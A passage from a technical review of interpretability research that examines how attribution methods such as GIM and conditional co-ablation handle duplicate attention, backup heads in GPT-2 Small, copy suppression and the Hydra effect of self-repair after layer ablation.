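A term in this sum is small if position $k$ has little weight or contributes about as much as position $j$. In the example, every term meets at least one of these conditions. The values don't have to be identical, since two different pieces of text that support the answer equally have the same $g$.

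Real softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove a bound instead. If all positions with weight above some small $\epsilon$ have the same $g$, then for each of them

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right|\le\epsilon\,s_j\sum_{k:\,s_k\le\epsilon}|g_j-g_k| .$$

The same algebra explains why ablation agrees with the gradient. The sum in the gradient formula equals $g_j-\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ weighted by attention. Removing score $j$ scales all the other weights up by $1/(1-s_j)$. If the $g$ values stay fixed, the logit changes by

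$$-\frac{s_j\,(g_j-\bar g)}{1-s_j},$$

which is the gradient times $-1/(1-s_j)$. For a weight of one half, that factor is only $-2$, so a tiny gradient means a tiny ablation effect. For a weight of 0.9997, it is more than 3,000, which is how a saturated score can have a tiny gradient and a large ablation effect.

With scores of 5, 5 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. The gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.0017. Removing one of them lowers the output by 0.003, and removing both lowers it by 0.997, to zero.

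Together, these two positions behave like one saturated source. Changing the head's query can lower both attention scores, so patching the query can reveal a large effect, and so can the softmax correction in AtP\*. Patching the key at only one of the positions can't reveal this effect, so even an accurate approximation to that patch should give an estimate near zero.

### The test in Llama-3.2 1B

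To find real cases, Edin and colleagues looked for sets of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1%, ranked by $g_js_j$. They kept a set if at least two of its weights were above 0.01 and the $g$ values at those positions were nearly equal (a standard deviation below 10% of the mean). They then removed the two largest scores, separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset that asks whether a document supports a claim, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

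Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 of them depending on the model and dataset. This shows that duplicates are common, but not that they account for much of the error in importance estimates. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, and each computes a separate set of attention weights at every position of a FEVER prompt, which averages 336 tokens. That makes about 172,000 sets per prompt, so even 1,200 cases would be under 1% of them. The selection also picks out the cases in which the algebra already predicts small separate effects, so the new findings are that these cases exist in trained models and that the missing effect appears when both scores are removed.

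### How GIM changes the gradient

GIM leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways.

To address duplicates, GIM raises the softmax *temperature*. Before computing the attention gradient, it divides the scores by 2 and recomputes the weights. This flattens the weights, so positions that contribute something different get more weight in the formula. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The gradient for each duplicate rises about 11-fold, from 0.0017 to 0.019 (leaving out a constant factor of one half), but is still far below the joint effect of 0.997. Changing the temperature doesn't help if every position in reach contributes equally.

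The second change treats the size $\sigma$ in each normalisation layer as a constant, which removes compensation from rescaling. The third, which GIM takes from the earlier method AttnLRP, divides the gradient by 2 wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an input $X=3$, a query $4X=12$ and a key $5X=15$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes 180, but multiplying the gradient by the change in $X$ gives 360, because the gradient includes the full effect twice, once through the query and once through the key.

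Halving is exact here only because the replacement value is zero. If $X$ goes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved one predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. Halving is also wrong for a component that affects only the query or only the key, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on circuits and input tokens

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the MIB circuit benchmark with GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were John-and-Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. GIM's average CPR (the strength of the right answer, so higher is better) was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients, 0.93 for attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. GIM beat integrated gradients on all eleven model-and-task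 pairs. The two were about equal on CMD, which measures the distance from the full model's behaviour.

Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on CPR because it distinguishes helpful edges from opposing ones well. For CMD, they ranked edges by absolute score, which discards that distinction. If they are right, part of GIM's lead has little to do with duplicates, since a duplicate with a score near zero would rank low either way.

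GIM no longer leads the benchmark. *Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking of components by training on the model's performance with many components swapped at once. It scores 5.6 on the official leaderboard's secret test set, while the runner-up scores 1.95. The paper also identifies two flaws in CPR. The margin has no upper limit, so very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. CPR also gives large circuits most of the weight, so a random ranking collects about 0.25 just from circuits that contain at least half of the components.

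The other evaluation ranked input tokens instead of edges. It covered seven instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets for question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. *Comprehensiveness* is the average drop in the output as an evaluator replaces tokens with a blank, starting with the highest-ranked. *Sufficiency* is the same average starting with the lowest-ranked, so a low value is better. On FEVER with Llama-3.2 1B, GIM had a comprehensiveness of 0.62, compared with 0.60 for AttnLRP and 0.28 for integrated gradients. GIM did best in most combinations, but AttnLRP was often close and sometimes ahead.

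Edin and colleagues also removed each of GIM's three changes in turn, using five of the models and all six datasets. Averaging their results over the 30 combinations gives:

| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without gradient division | 0.36 | 0.60 |

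The GIM paper concludes that each change contributes meaningfully, but the higher temperature adds very little on average. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, comprehensiveness was better without it on five of the six datasets. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, adding only the higher temperature to the ordinary gradient left average comprehensiveness almost unchanged, going from 0.34 to 0.33, while adding only the other two changes raised it to 0.67. The evidence that GIM ranks tokens well therefore mostly supports the other two changes. The researchers didn't repeat this test on circuits because of the compute required, but they expected the improvements to carry over.

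### What it means to credit a duplicate

GIM credits an attention score even if removing that score alone doesn't change the output. This makes sense if importance means a score's effect as part of a group, that is, whether the output would change if the score and those that can replace it were all suppressed. More commonly, importance means the effect of removing one score while everything else stays intact. Under that definition, each duplicate's importance is close to zero, and GIM's higher estimate is an error.

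Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between measuring joint and individual effects depends on the causal question. The joint effect is the right target if changing an early component would alter both scores, and the individual effect is right if it would alter only one. GIM treats every change as affecting all the interacting scores, without testing whether it does. Edin and colleagues describe this assumption as naive.

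Evaluation by cumulative removal largely assumes that importance is defined by the effect of removing tokens as a group. Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of which are each enough for the answer, and the other eight have negligible effects. The output falls from 1 to 0 only once both important tokens are removed.

| Ranking of the two duplicates | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Both first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
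| One first, one last | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both last | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A method that correctly reports the effect of removing each token alone gives both duplicates a score of zero. They can then rank last, behind tokens with tiny effects, which can give the method the worst result on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A method must credit both duplicates to do well on comprehensiveness. Crediting one is enough for sufficiency, and for a circuit test that keeps the top-ranked edges and corrupts the rest.

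In the benchmark results, patching each edge separately, which measures individual effects exactly, had a CPR of 0.85 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, while GIM had 2.47. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, however, exact patching scored slightly higher than GIM, at 2.30 against 2.24. For whole heads and MLP layers, *Matryoshka attribution* counts single-component patching among the strong baselines. Interactions clearly matter in some of these tests, but they could be of many kinds besides duplicate attention.

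### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang judged GIM by the individual definition, though they accept that it has a different purpose. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching, with an average error of 55% on the five most important heads, compared with 18%. It also did worse on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, where only 24% of its top five heads matched those from exact patching, compared with 46% for attribution patching. GIM was more accurate in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M that covered all heads, with an error of 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching.

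Zhang and Wang also see GIM, like AtP\*, as a local fix for an error that mostly arises further downstream. Their evidence for this is weak, as explained in the previous section. The word "local" is also only partly accurate for GIM, which changes the gradient at every attention, normalisation and gated MLP layer during the backward pass.

But the objection does identify a limit. The derivation above holds each $g_j$ fixed, although removing two scores together may change how later layers respond. The higher temperature helps only with duplicates that compete within the same softmax. Suppose two heads each write 1, and a later neuron outputs the smaller of 1 and their sum. Removing either head changes nothing, and both gradients are zero because the neuron's output is constant when the sum is near 2. Neither a higher temperature nor a second-order correction can fix this. Only removing both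 heads would reveal that the output depends on them.

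## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Trained models also contain heads that can replace one another. The best-studied ones help GPT-2 Small complete the John-and-Mary sentences, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called *indirect object identification*. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", John is the subject and appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object and the right answer. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time, and the average margin was 3.56.

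### The circuit

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour back from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. These include *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. *S-inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 carry the result to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John". The *name movers* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

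Wang and colleagues found the name movers using *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths that reach the model's output without passing through another attention head. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) had the largest positive effects. Their attention to the right name averaged 0.59. These heads also copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name through the weights of one of them, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

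Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them *negative name movers*.

### How the backups came to light

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three known ones at once, and the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative heads also opposed the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported it.

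They kept eight of the heads that now contributed more than 2% and had no other role in the circuit, and named them *backup name movers*. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and one favors "John". The last, 9.7, attends to the second "John", and the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively. Later work treats these eight heads as the correct answer, so a method that "recovers the backups" also reproduces some arbitrary choices.

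The backup heads showed that a circuit can match the intact model and still leave out something important. When everything outside the circuit's 26 heads was mean-ablated, its margin was 0.46 below the full model's. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so adding the backups gained nothing on this test.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a *completeness* test. Let $F$ be the average margin, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. A complete circuit keeps

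$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

small for every $K$. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If $K$ is the three name movers, the simpler circuit has nothing left to copy the name with, while the full model hardly changes, so the gap is large.

There are too many sets $K$ to test them all. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, and the simpler circuit did much worse. But a greedy search found sets for which the 26-head circuit's gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit with backups is incomplete too. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps. The sets from the search mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

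### Copy suppression

The negative heads make more sense on ordinary text than on this task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 mainly suppresses copying on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the John-and-Mary task, the same mechanism lowers the margin because the copied word is the right answer.

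Part of their evidence comes from the weights alone. They calculated what the head would do to the logits if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on the output remained:

$$1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}=76.9\% .$$

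Here $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, and $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ is the same average when the ablation leaves copy suppression intact. Copy suppression explains only 45% if we instead measure the absolute change in the model's loss.

Copy suppression is not limited to names. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. studied heads that seem to promote known facts over false statements in the prompt. They concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

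Copy suppression offsets an ablation without any head having to take over a new job. Once the name movers stop copying "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less. This is an example of erasure. To calculate how much of the repair it accounts for, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution to the margin before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$):

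$$\text{share}_c=\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)} .$$

The two negative heads together had a share of 39%. The denominator is the net change summed over heads, so any head that changed in the opposite direction inflates the other heads' shares.

Judging by the weights, a backup head attends less to a name when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup head attend more to "Mary" and copy the name more strongly.

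McDougall and colleagues couldn't fully explain either response. In their simple account of copy suppression, the negative heads react to the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", but the rest of the output matters slightly more. For most backups, keeping only the rest gave almost the same result, so something other than the prediction must hold them back. Wang and colleagues had guessed, without testing it, that the backups are explained by dropout (the practice of switching off random parts of a network during training). McDougall and colleagues did find weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

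In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured how strongly the negative heads depend on the name movers. On average over eight prompt variants, mean-ablating the two negative heads raised the margin by 2.27, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had already been removed. Ahmad and colleagues would call this standing opposition rather than repair.

### How much of the repair comes from the backups

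In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured every head's direct contribution before and after zero-ablating the three name movers. They used 96 sentences from a single template, on which the intact model's margin is 2.57.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
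| All other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Margin of the whole model** | **2.57** | **2.29** |

(The contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because the MLP layers and the token encoding contribute too.)

The model loses 2.52 and recovers almost all of it. About half of the repair among heads comes from outside the backup group. Gong and colleagues attribute the recovery to the backup heads, but they report a gain of 1.11 from those heads and 1.17 from the others. Those other heads include the two negative heads, so the split fits well with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found.

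Even so, the backups matter a great deal once the name movers are removed. Ablating the eleven heads one at a time lowers the margin by a total of 0.67, while ablating them together lowers it by 1.30, 1.9 times as much. Random groups of the same size showed no such excess.

Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation. Removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.46, removing the backups reduced it by 0.35, and removing both groups reduced it by 1.87, or 2.3 times the sum. The ratio for whole groups in Gong and colleagues' data is 2.2, so the excess doesn't depend much on the replacement value.

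The effect of removing only the name movers is less stable. Erramilli's zero-ablation results over the eight prompt variants imply that removing them raised the margin by about 0.1 on average. A researcher who ran only that test would conclude that the name movers slightly hinder the task.

Nor are the eleven heads the whole story. With all of them gone, about half of the margin remains in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

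### The conditional score

Conditional co-ablation is a search method based on this observation. It starts with a set of heads $S$ that the analyst already considers important, here the three name movers. It then scores every other head by how much more its removal matters once $S$ has been removed.

Let $z_M$ be the model's logits after zero-ablating the set $M$, and $z_\varnothing$ the intact logits. The effect of removing head $u$ is

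$$\delta_u=z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}$$

in the intact model and

$$\delta_{u\mid S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

after the removal of $S$. The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$\text{score}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta_u),\qquad \mathcal E(v)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect this variance, nor does changing the logit of a token the model would never pick. Computing the score doesn't require gradients or a list of right answers. Scoring the 141 heads outside $S$ takes 284 forward passes over the prompts.

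Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model filters out heads that were already important. The score is designed to find backup heads, so it can miss other sources of repair. A negative head, for example, matters less after the name movers are removed, so it will tend to get a negative score even though its weaker effect restores part of the margin.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

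Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to measurements of single components in the intact model. Their construction amounts to a network with the output

$$y=q+(1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal, and $b=1$ is the backup's activation. In the intact network, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1-q=0$, and setting $b$ to zero changes nothing. Now add a component $n$ that is also active at 1 but doesn't feed into the output at all. It has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as $b$, so any score that uses only these three quantities must rate the two equally.

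Removing the primary makes it possible to distinguish $b$ from $n$. The output becomes $y=b$, which is still 1. Ablating $b$ now lowers the output to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

The proof shows that such a case can exist, but it assumes a perfectly dormant backup. The backups in GPT-2 Small aren't perfectly dormant, since they already contribute 0.57 to the margin. The proof also doesn't cover other evidence from the intact model, such as where a head attends or whether it is active on the same prompts as the name movers.

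### What the score adds up

A second result describes what the conditional measurement contains. For two components, the *interaction* is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

$$I_{\{u,s\}}=\delta_{\{u,s\}}-\delta_u-\delta_s .$$

Here $\delta_M=z_\varnothing-z_M$ is the effect of removing the whole set $M$. Larger sets have interactions too, each defined as what remains after subtracting everything that smaller sets explain:

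$$I_T=\sum_{A\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\delta_A .$$

The effect of any removal is then the sum of the interactions of all the nonempty sets inside it. Since $\delta_{u\mid S}=\delta_{S\cup\{u\}}-\delta_S$, every interaction that doesn't involve $u$ cancels, and what remains is

$$\delta_{u\mid S}-\delta_u=\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}} .$$

The change in a head's effect is therefore the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, in pairs, triples and so on.

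Three components can matter together even if no pair of them does. If a network outputs the smaller of 1 and $a+b+c$, with all three equal to 1, the output changes only when all three are removed. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, but the triple interaction is 1. A researcher who ablated $c$ with only $a$, or with only $b$, would find no effect. Ablating $c$ after removing both $a$ and $b$ reveals its full effect.

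In GPT-2 Small, higher-order interactions matter little. A version of the score that uses only pairwise interactions ranks the backup heads almost as well, though it takes twice as many forward passes. The identity holds for any function of a set of components, so it explains what the method measures but isn't evidence that transformers contain backups.

### How well it recovers the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 candidate heads and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method can score well just by favouring late heads. For some methods, Gong and colleagues also report the ROC-AUC among heads in those layers alone.

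| Ranking of heads | All layers | Last three layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head, intact model | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Change in direct contribution to the margin | 0.971 | 0.887 |

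Gong and colleagues mainly compare their conditional score, which reaches 0.941, with GradDrop, which reaches 0.665 and is the best of the intact-model attribution methods they tested. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Both figures are for zero ablation, and with mean ablation, removing one head at a time reaches 0.753, although the conditional score rises to 0.974. The conditional score also takes the name movers as an input, which GradDrop doesn't.

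A fairer comparison gives the gradient methods the same information. Running GradDrop only after removing the name movers gives 0.779. Subtracting each head's GradDrop score in the intact model from its score after the removal gives 0.938, almost the same as conditional co-ablation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing the two states, and using exact ablations instead of gradients adds almost nothing here.

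Two intact-model measures in the table also do nearly as well or better across all layers, but both fall below 0.8 among late heads, which suggests that much of their success comes from picking out the right layers. The attention measure also requires knowing beforehand what a name mover attends to.

The simplest measure in the table, the change in direct contribution, reaches 0.971. Unlike conditional co-ablation, it requires knowing which two names the model is choosing between. Some of its lead comes from its close resemblance to the procedure that Wang and colleagues used to pick the eight heads. Conditional co-ablation benefits from the same circularity, because the labels come from an experiment that removed the same three heads.

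Gong and colleagues tried to avoid this by building a second set of backups without removing anything. They chose five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. On these heads, the conditional score reached 0.983 and single ablation only 0.444. The conditional result is useful evidence, but single ablation's low score was nearly guaranteed because they selected the heads for having small contributions.

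The recovery is less impressive at the top of the list, where four of the eight highest-ranked heads and about six of the top twenty are documented backups.

### The choice of the first set

The method can't find the name movers itself, so they have to be supplied as the first set. To test how much depends on this choice, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. With these as the first set, the score recovered the backups at about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any disturbance of that size.

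The first set doesn't need to be complete, since one name mover is enough for a recovery of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm, because adding one to the three name movers lowers recovery to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads respond only when the three name movers are set to zero. They scaled the name movers down in steps of 25%, and the backups' response grew steadily from the first step. The response is therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of the unusual state that full ablation creates.

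### Freezing the backups

A head can become more active after an ablation without contributing to the repair. To check for this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held a chosen set of heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. If those heads contribute to the repair, the margin should fall further than when they are free to respond.

The eight heads with the highest conditional scores help keep the margin up. Freezing them lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

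But this test can't show that they are the right heads. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads lowered the margin by 1.36, though none of them is a documented backup. Freezing the heads whose activity correlates with that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97. Gong and colleagues accept that a larger drop in the margin doesn't mean a better match. Freezing a negative head would also lower the margin, because the head would keep suppressing a name that the name movers no longer copy.

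### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues next ran a narrower version of the completeness test, using only the name movers as $K$. They measured how much removing the name movers lowers the margin in the full model and in the circuit, then took the difference between the two drops.

| Circuit | Difference from the full model's response |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
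| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the eight highest conditional scores | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |

Adding the heads with the highest conditional scores halves the difference, which is slightly better than adding the documented backups. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gives the best result. But that ranking is much worse at finding backups (0.758), and its top eight heads include only one, so heads that are mostly not backups can evidently still match one response.

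Gong and colleagues therefore also removed the selected heads together with the name movers, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average difference in margin was 0.99 for heads selected by the conditional score and 1.24 for random heads. They describe the match as close. The output probabilities do match closely, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. The description is harder to accept for the margin, because the removal they were trying to reproduce changes the margin by only 1.30.

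### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure how much each head contributes to repair. They tested four first sets in GPT-2 Small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), with three prompt templates each. The conditional score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201).

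Even for the name movers it was only 0.204. One reason may be that freezing counts negative heads as contributing to repair, while the score ranks them lower. Another may be that most heads contribute almost nothing to repair, so their order is largely noise. Either way, a high score is weak evidence of how much a particular head contributes.

In the last experiment, Gong and colleagues tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by the method under test, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Removing heads chosen by the conditional score did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, on average 6.7 times as much. For GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, the average was 6.9 times as much. Conditioning therefore doesn't have the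 large advantage on induction heads that it has on the name movers.

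## Removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small serve one task. McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a model more than 50 times larger, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and removed whole layers instead of single heads. The model alternates 32 attention layers with 32 MLP layers.

The prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each of the 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he plays, and leaves the model to supply the fact ("baseball"). McGrath and colleagues measured every layer at the last position in two ways. Unembedding gave the direct effect. For the total effect they used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects, which comes to about 1.2 million ablated runs. (Mean ablation averages the activations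 first and then runs the network once, so in a nonlinear network it can give a different result.)

Ablation showed the smaller effect for most prompts and layers, although the researchers had expected it to show the larger one because it should also damage later layers. The two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers.

To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again in the ablated network. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The other attention layers' effects hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less.

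### Two ways to offset a loss

McGrath and colleagues called the response of attention layer 20 the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The response of the MLP layers is a reduction in erasure. A toy equation covers both:

$$y=x+f(x,u).$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is what an earlier component writes (equal to $u$ in the intact network), and $f$ is what a later component writes. For erasure, $f=-x$. For the Hydra effect, $f$ is 0 as long as $x=u$, and $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to zero has these results:

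| | Erasure: intact → ablated | Hydra effect: intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier component, $x$ | $u$ → 0 | $u$ → 0 |
| Later component, $f$ | $-u$ → 0 | 0 → $u$ |
| Output, $y$ | 0 → 0 | $u$ → $u$ |

In both columns, the later component's contribution rises by $u$, the amount the earlier one lost, so the total effect is zero. The two mechanisms differ in the later component's contribution in the intact network, which is negative under erasure and zero under the Hydra effect.

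A low ablation score means different things in these two cases. With complete erasure, the earlier component never affected the output, so a score of zero is arguably correct. Under the Hydra effect, the earlier component supplied the whole answer, and it scores zero only because another component could have supplied it too.

### How much comes back

For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers:

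$$\text{CE}=\sum_{\text{later attention}}\Delta\text{DE}+\sum_{\text{later MLP}}\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If we ignore changes in normalisation, removing a layer that contributed $d$ to the answer's logit has a total effect of $-d+\text{CE}$, where CE is the compensation. For each attention layer, the researchers then fitted a line relating CE to the direct effect, with one point per prompt.

The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, so compensation was incomplete there. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit lowers that logit by only 0.6, because later layers restore 1.4.

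The 92% measures how closely the points follow the line, not the share of the loss that is restored. A network that reliably restored only 10% of the loss could produce an equally good fit.

The relationship does not hold at either end of the network. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, yet removing them does a lot of damage. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate for their removal.

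Attention contributes considerably more to the response when the ablated layer is early. By layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation comes from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure, although the paper attributes it to the Hydra effect.

McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear, but they tested this only across prompts. Both toy functions would fit a line with a slope of one perfectly in that test, even though the Hydra version switches abruptly. Testing whether compensation grows gradually requires removing the signal in steps, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues base their case for standing opposition on such graded removals.

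The study also measured only one logit, so it does not show whether attention layer 20 restores just the push towards "baseball" or also the information that later layers would have used from layer 18. It does not establish the purpose of the erasing MLP layers either. McGrath and colleagues ask whether these layers might look like a form of recalibration if one considered more tokens than the top one.

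### Why a network would compensate

The ability to cope with a missing layer looks like a waste of parameters, because no ordinary input removes a layer. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, since it trains a network to work without some of its parts. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without any form of dropout, including the kind that skips whole layers.

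This shows that compensation can arise without dropout, which McGrath and colleagues say disproves the hypothesis. But dropout may still have contributed to compensation in GPT-2, which was trained with it. Training the same architecture with and without dropout would test this more directly.

They suggest "natural dropout" as an explanation. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a network that can tolerate the failure will do better until the component recovers. They call this a conjecture and didn't test it. They also mention superposition (storing more features than the network has dimensions) as an alternative that others have proposed.

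Rushing and Nanda favour a different hypothesis, *iterative inference*, though they describe it as speculative. On this account, the current state of the stream is a guess that each layer refines. Several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. In support, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small start moving names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. However, the model doesn't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, which counts against the hypothesis.

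All these accounts are meant to explain a capacity that seems useless in the intact network, which is true only of the Hydra effect. The MLP layers that erase already do so on ordinary inputs. If erasure is useful there, the partial recovery after an ablation needs no separate explanation. Erasure accounts for almost all of the response at layer 23, so less than the full 70% still needs explaining.

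### Layers that oppose the previous layer

Opposition between layers also appears without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, counting attention and MLP together as one layer. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers' contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. Independent random vectors with the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a cosine similarity within 0.016 of zero.

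They then varied how much of the previous layer's contribution reached the next layer, from none to double the normal amount. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that amount. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, partly replacing it. As in Chinchilla, most of the opposition came from the MLP layers.

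Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose and reject", in which a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. They didn't test this hypothesis directly. Their main support comes from small changes along the 50 directions in which the previous layer's contribution is strongest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance. The next layer almost fully cancelled the changes along some of these directions and amplified those along others, which looks selective.

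*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) added the missing control, the same layer's contribution at a different token. On the same model and text, the next layer cancelled about 34% of a small change in the direction of the previous layer's contribution at the token itself, 35% in the direction of its contribution at another token, and 31% in a random direction. The other token's contribution showed the same mix of cancelled and amplified directions. The next layer therefore doesn't specifically cancel what the previous layer has just written.

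To measure the cancelling, they removed the previous layer's contribution $v$ from the input $x$ of the next MLP layer, $m$:

$$D=\frac{\hat v\cdot\big(m(x-v)-m(x)\big)}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

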